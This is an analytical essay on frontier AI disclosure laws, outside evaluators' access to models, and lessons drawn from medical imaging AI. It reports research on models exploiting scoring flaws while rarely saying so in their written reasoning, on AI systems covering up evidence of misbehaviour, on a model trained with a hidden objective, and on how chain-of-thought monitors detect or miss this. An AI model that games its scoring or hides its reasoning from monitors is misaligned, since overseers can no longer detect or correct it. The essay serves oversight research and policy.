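The second premise is true, but for two different reasons. Researchers have tested explanations on clinicians and found no clear benefit when the AI was wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether disclosure about a device helps anyone catch its errors. That lack of evidence is enough to conclude that legislators should not yet count on disclosure, though it may still be useful. The other two premises need more qualification.

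### What the frontier laws require

| Law | Disclosure | Independent audit | Outside access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | None | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Every year from 2028 | Presumably what the auditor needs |
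| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Technical documents, a public summary of training data, and incident reports for the riskiest models | Not routine, but the Commission can appoint experts | The Commission can demand it |

All four laws mainly require disclosure. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. With each new model, the developer must summarise its assessment and describe how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to involve any. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks. A company that redacts part of a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why. This rule improves on FDA's device summaries, where a missing item could mean the company did no test or did one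 and left it out.

Illinois adds an audit, and its value will depend on whether auditors check that a company followed its own framework or that its conclusions about risk are right. In imaging, the first kind of audit would be like confirming that a manual warns about thick slices without testing the software on any.

The EU goes furthest on access to models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", and developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can demand access to the model itself.

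None of these laws requires a model to give reasons for individual outputs, so the first premise is right only about disclosure. This weakens the argument considerably, because the imaging evidence is strongest on explanations and weakest on disclosure, which makes up most of what the frontier laws require. The experiments on explanations are still relevant to companies and evaluators, who voluntarily read models' written reasoning to look for misconduct.

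### How far the two cases are alike

A brain-bleed detector checks one type of scan for one problem, so its maker can warn users that it misses more bleeds on thick slices. A frontier model might review contracts and also repair billing software. No developer could list every task such a model does badly, so users probably learn less from general disclosure than they do in imaging.

The right answer is also harder to establish for frontier AI. A biopsy or a year of follow-up usually shows whether the software was wrong about a mammogram, but no comparable test shows how much AI is speeding up the development of its own successors, and much of the debate about frontier risk depends on that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks on the question at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026),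 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If Anthropic had claimed 1.5 times, nobody could have said with confidence that the claim was an error, so there is no count of errors from which to calculate a detection rate.

Frontier models also change faster than medical imaging software. The MASAI trial tested a product that was updated only occasionally, yet its final results applied to an older version by the time they came out. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Adding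 the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. A disclosure duty that starts when a model goes on sale would miss these unreleased models.

These three differences all make disclosure less likely to reveal errors in frontier AI than in imaging, so the conclusion still holds even though they count against the third premise.

The people doing the checking also differ, this time in frontier AI's favour. METR's assessment took roughly 1,100 working hours, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. A radiologist with a full reading list has perhaps a few minutes per scan. The imaging research suggested that auditors, such as METR's staff, learn more from an imperfect explanation than a clinician with one patient does, because they can examine many cases and alter the inputs. But many people who use frontier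 models are in the clinician's position. A programmer approving an AI agent's two-hundredth change of the day has little time and has seen the agent be right many times, conditions that encourage automation bias.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text has an advantage over a saliency map, which a separate procedure calculates afterwards. The model uses this text as input as it continues, so the text can help determine the answer, although it can also leave out parts of the reasoning.

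In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often two models' stated reasoning disclosed a known influence on their answers. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. They also trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

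As with the planted hospital tags in Adebayo and colleagues' study, the strength of this design is that the researchers knew the true cause of the output. But a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning reveals much more when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. Many of the most dangerous tasks are probably hard in this sense. It is unclear how long that will remain true, because a more capable model can do more without writing out the steps.

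Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to an auditor. Suppose a model relies on an improper cue and mentions it 25% of the time, independently in each case. Someone who reads one case has a one in four chance of seeing it. Someone who reads 20 cases has a better than 99% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.997

If the model mentions the cue only 2% of the time, the chance over 20 cases falls to about 33%, and the auditor would need roughly 150 cases to reach 95%. This assumes that the omissions are random. The calculation would not hold for a model that systematically failed to mention the cue in serious cases, just as a heatmap method that highlights every metal marker misleads an auditor however many X-rays they look at.

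There is some direct evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps specialists. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating on test tasks and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. In this case, disclosure helped specialists interpret an explanation, a combination the clinician experiments did not test.

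More recent work comes closer to a proper reader study. METR (2026) had one AI model monitor another and flag when it was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one, and measured how much access to the written reasoning changed the results. Many of the imaging studies lacked this comparison, although METR's reader was itself an AI model. By October 2026, according to its *Updates* list, METR was warning that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and saying that companies should treat their tools for observing models as critical to security. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence than a heatmap for some purposes, but its usefulness has to be measured again for each new generation of models.

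### Anthropic's August risk report

The best-documented case of outsiders correcting a frontier AI disclosure concerns a single phrase. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report of 186 pages, including supporting material. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI assistance had made the company's research significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not believe it was yet twice as fast.

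METR had access to a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private text, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private numbers that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

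The difference mattered because Anthropic had attached consequences to that number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the company's safety policy, under which progress counts as dramatically accelerated when Anthropic observes or expects it to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

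California's ban on misleading statements would probably not have caught the August wording, which matched the company's central estimate. Readers of the public report could not tell how close to two that estimate was. Outside access revealed this, which supports the view that frontier rules need more than disclosure.

The private version already contained the doubt, so METR did not discover something Anthropic had missed. The case is more like a hospital getting to read FDA's file on a device than a radiologist catching a missed bleed. The correction also came about twelve weeks after the report. At double the old pace, twelve weeks brings nearly as much progress as six months did before.

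The public still cannot check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the information could help other developers to speed up. The remaining public evidence was mainly an index of benchmark scores. It gave an acceleration of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the rest, as they trust FDA on tests that a device summary omits.

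Outside reviewers had found other faults before this one. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time testing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies. Access helped the evaluators catch these errors, but nobody knows how many others they missed, so their detection rate can't be calculated.

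Disclosure can also reveal a fault without an outsider's help. In the same August report, Anthropic revealed that its bioweapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own February verdict (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because the company revealed so much that it did not have to. Preparing a public report may make a company look harder at its own safeguards. The imaging studies examined what readers learned from disclosure but did not measure this effect on the company, so they may understate its value.

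### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have since brought outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its evaluators. Apollo Research has described its work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has done so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

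| Company and assessor | Size or length | What the assessors examine | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR's study of acceleration | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | How far AI is speeding up research | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic: METR's embedded team | Six staff | Risks, with access like an employee's | Narrow categories; no veto over reports |
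| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to undermine controls during training, testing and internal use | Confidential information, with possible delays |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Confidential information, with possible delays |

The formal terms of a review are a poor guide to how much of it the public sees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. That review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report, whereas the study of acceleration drew on training data and staff interviews and lost most of its best evidence to redaction. Evaluators with deeper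 access see more confidential information, so the company has more to remove.

The right to describe the redactions is therefore valuable. Without it, readers could mistake a heavily redacted report for one based on little evidence. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the topics it could not discuss. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

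The companies also control what the assessors look at. Midway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. OpenAI's assessors have narrower scopes than the METR team at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Unlike a voluntary arrangement, a statute could at least prevent a company from withdrawing access after an awkward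 finding.

### Would an FDA for AI do better?

Some researchers would go beyond access and require approval before sale. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate safety to a regulator, that the regulator should examine the evidence directly, and that oversight should continue from development until after release. An approval law would make a company with a weak assessment wait, whereas a disclosure law would let it start selling once it had published the assessment.

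The holds FDA cited when it refused Harrison.ai's petition show that reviewers with access and the power to refuse can find problems before a product is sold, even if some of those problems were only poor descriptions of good tests. The trial of IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-disease product, also offers a procedure worth copying. FDA and the company agreed on targets in advance, and an outside firm held the results.

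Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024) they examine "approval regulation", in which a government licence depends on a minimum of experiments, and find several places where it fits frontier AI badly:

- **The product is hard to define.** This is already a problem in imaging, where a coloured patch can move software from one legal class to another. A frontier model comes with instructions and tools that its developer can change at any time.
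- **Nobody knows the odds.** FDA could set a sensitivity target for IDx-DR because doctors know how common the disease is and what a missed case costs. No regulator has comparable figures for a catastrophe that has never happened.
- **Harm can spread.** A faulty detector injures patients at the hospitals that use it. A model that helped someone release a pathogen would injure people who had never touched it, and a trial with consenting participants would not measure that.
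- **Many parties share the work.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third connect it to a bank's payment system.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They expect that experience with other forms of AI regulation and better testing methods could overcome some of these difficulties. Their second objection seems the hardest to answer, because it would remain even if the law defined the product perfectly.

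Approval just before sale can also come too late. METR argued in a January 2025 note that models can be dangerous before public deployment, since a developer's own staff may already be using them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal partly addresses this by starting oversight during development.

"An FDA for AI" could also mean either stringent premarket approval, which the phrase brings to mind, or comparison with an earlier product, which is how most imaging AI reached the US market. Under the comparison route, a frontier developer could release a new model by showing that it was about as safe as the last one. If each model were 5% riskier than its predecessor, a difference small enough to pass as equivalent, the tenth successor would be 63% riskier than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Legislators who want the benefits of approval would need to set fixed standards rather than allow a chain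 of comparisons.

### Design lessons and how well imaging supports them

| Lesson for frontier rules | Support from imaging | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do not count explanations to ordinary users as a safeguard until a test shows that users catch more errors | Strong | Large experiments found no clear benefit when the AI was wrong |
| Do not judge a rule by the number of incident reports | Strong | Reports lack a count of uses and miss the errors that people catch |
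| Give explanations to auditors who can alter inputs and rerun the model | Moderate | Specialists exposed shortcuts this way, but usually had hints about where to look |
| Agree on pass marks in advance and let outsiders hold the results | Moderate | IDx-DR's trial worked well, but on a narrow task with a known answer |
| Require developers to state which tests they did not do | Moderate for clarity, weak for safety | Silence in device summaries misled later readers; nobody has shown that fuller summaries prevent errors |
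| Give outside assessors access, with a right to describe redactions | Weak | The main evidence comes from frontier AI itself |

The first lesson applies most directly to people who approve a model's work one item at a time. The evidence is more favourable when specialists use written reasoning, so it would be a mistake to cite the lesson against that use. The last lesson may be the most valuable of the six, but the case for it should rest on METR's reviews rather than the imaging literature, which barely covers evaluators working inside a company.

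The further test in the argument's conclusion is feasible, because researchers can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether others find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only question the model, and it failed. Four teams and one model are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal.

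A regulator could run the same exercise on a larger scale, giving some teams only the disclosures the law requires and others the disclosures plus access to the model. If the first group found 25% of the planted faults and the second found 75%, the formula used earlier for explanation trials gives 7.84 × 0.375 ÷ 0.25, or about 12 faulty models per group. The approximation is rough at such small numbers, so 20 would be safer. The exercise would also need some sound models to measure how often each group raised false alarms. A third group, given written reasoning but no other access, could show how much the reasoning adds. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the results would be more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how many real faults auditors would catch. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, so there is time to learn what auditors need to see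 before other states copy the requirement.
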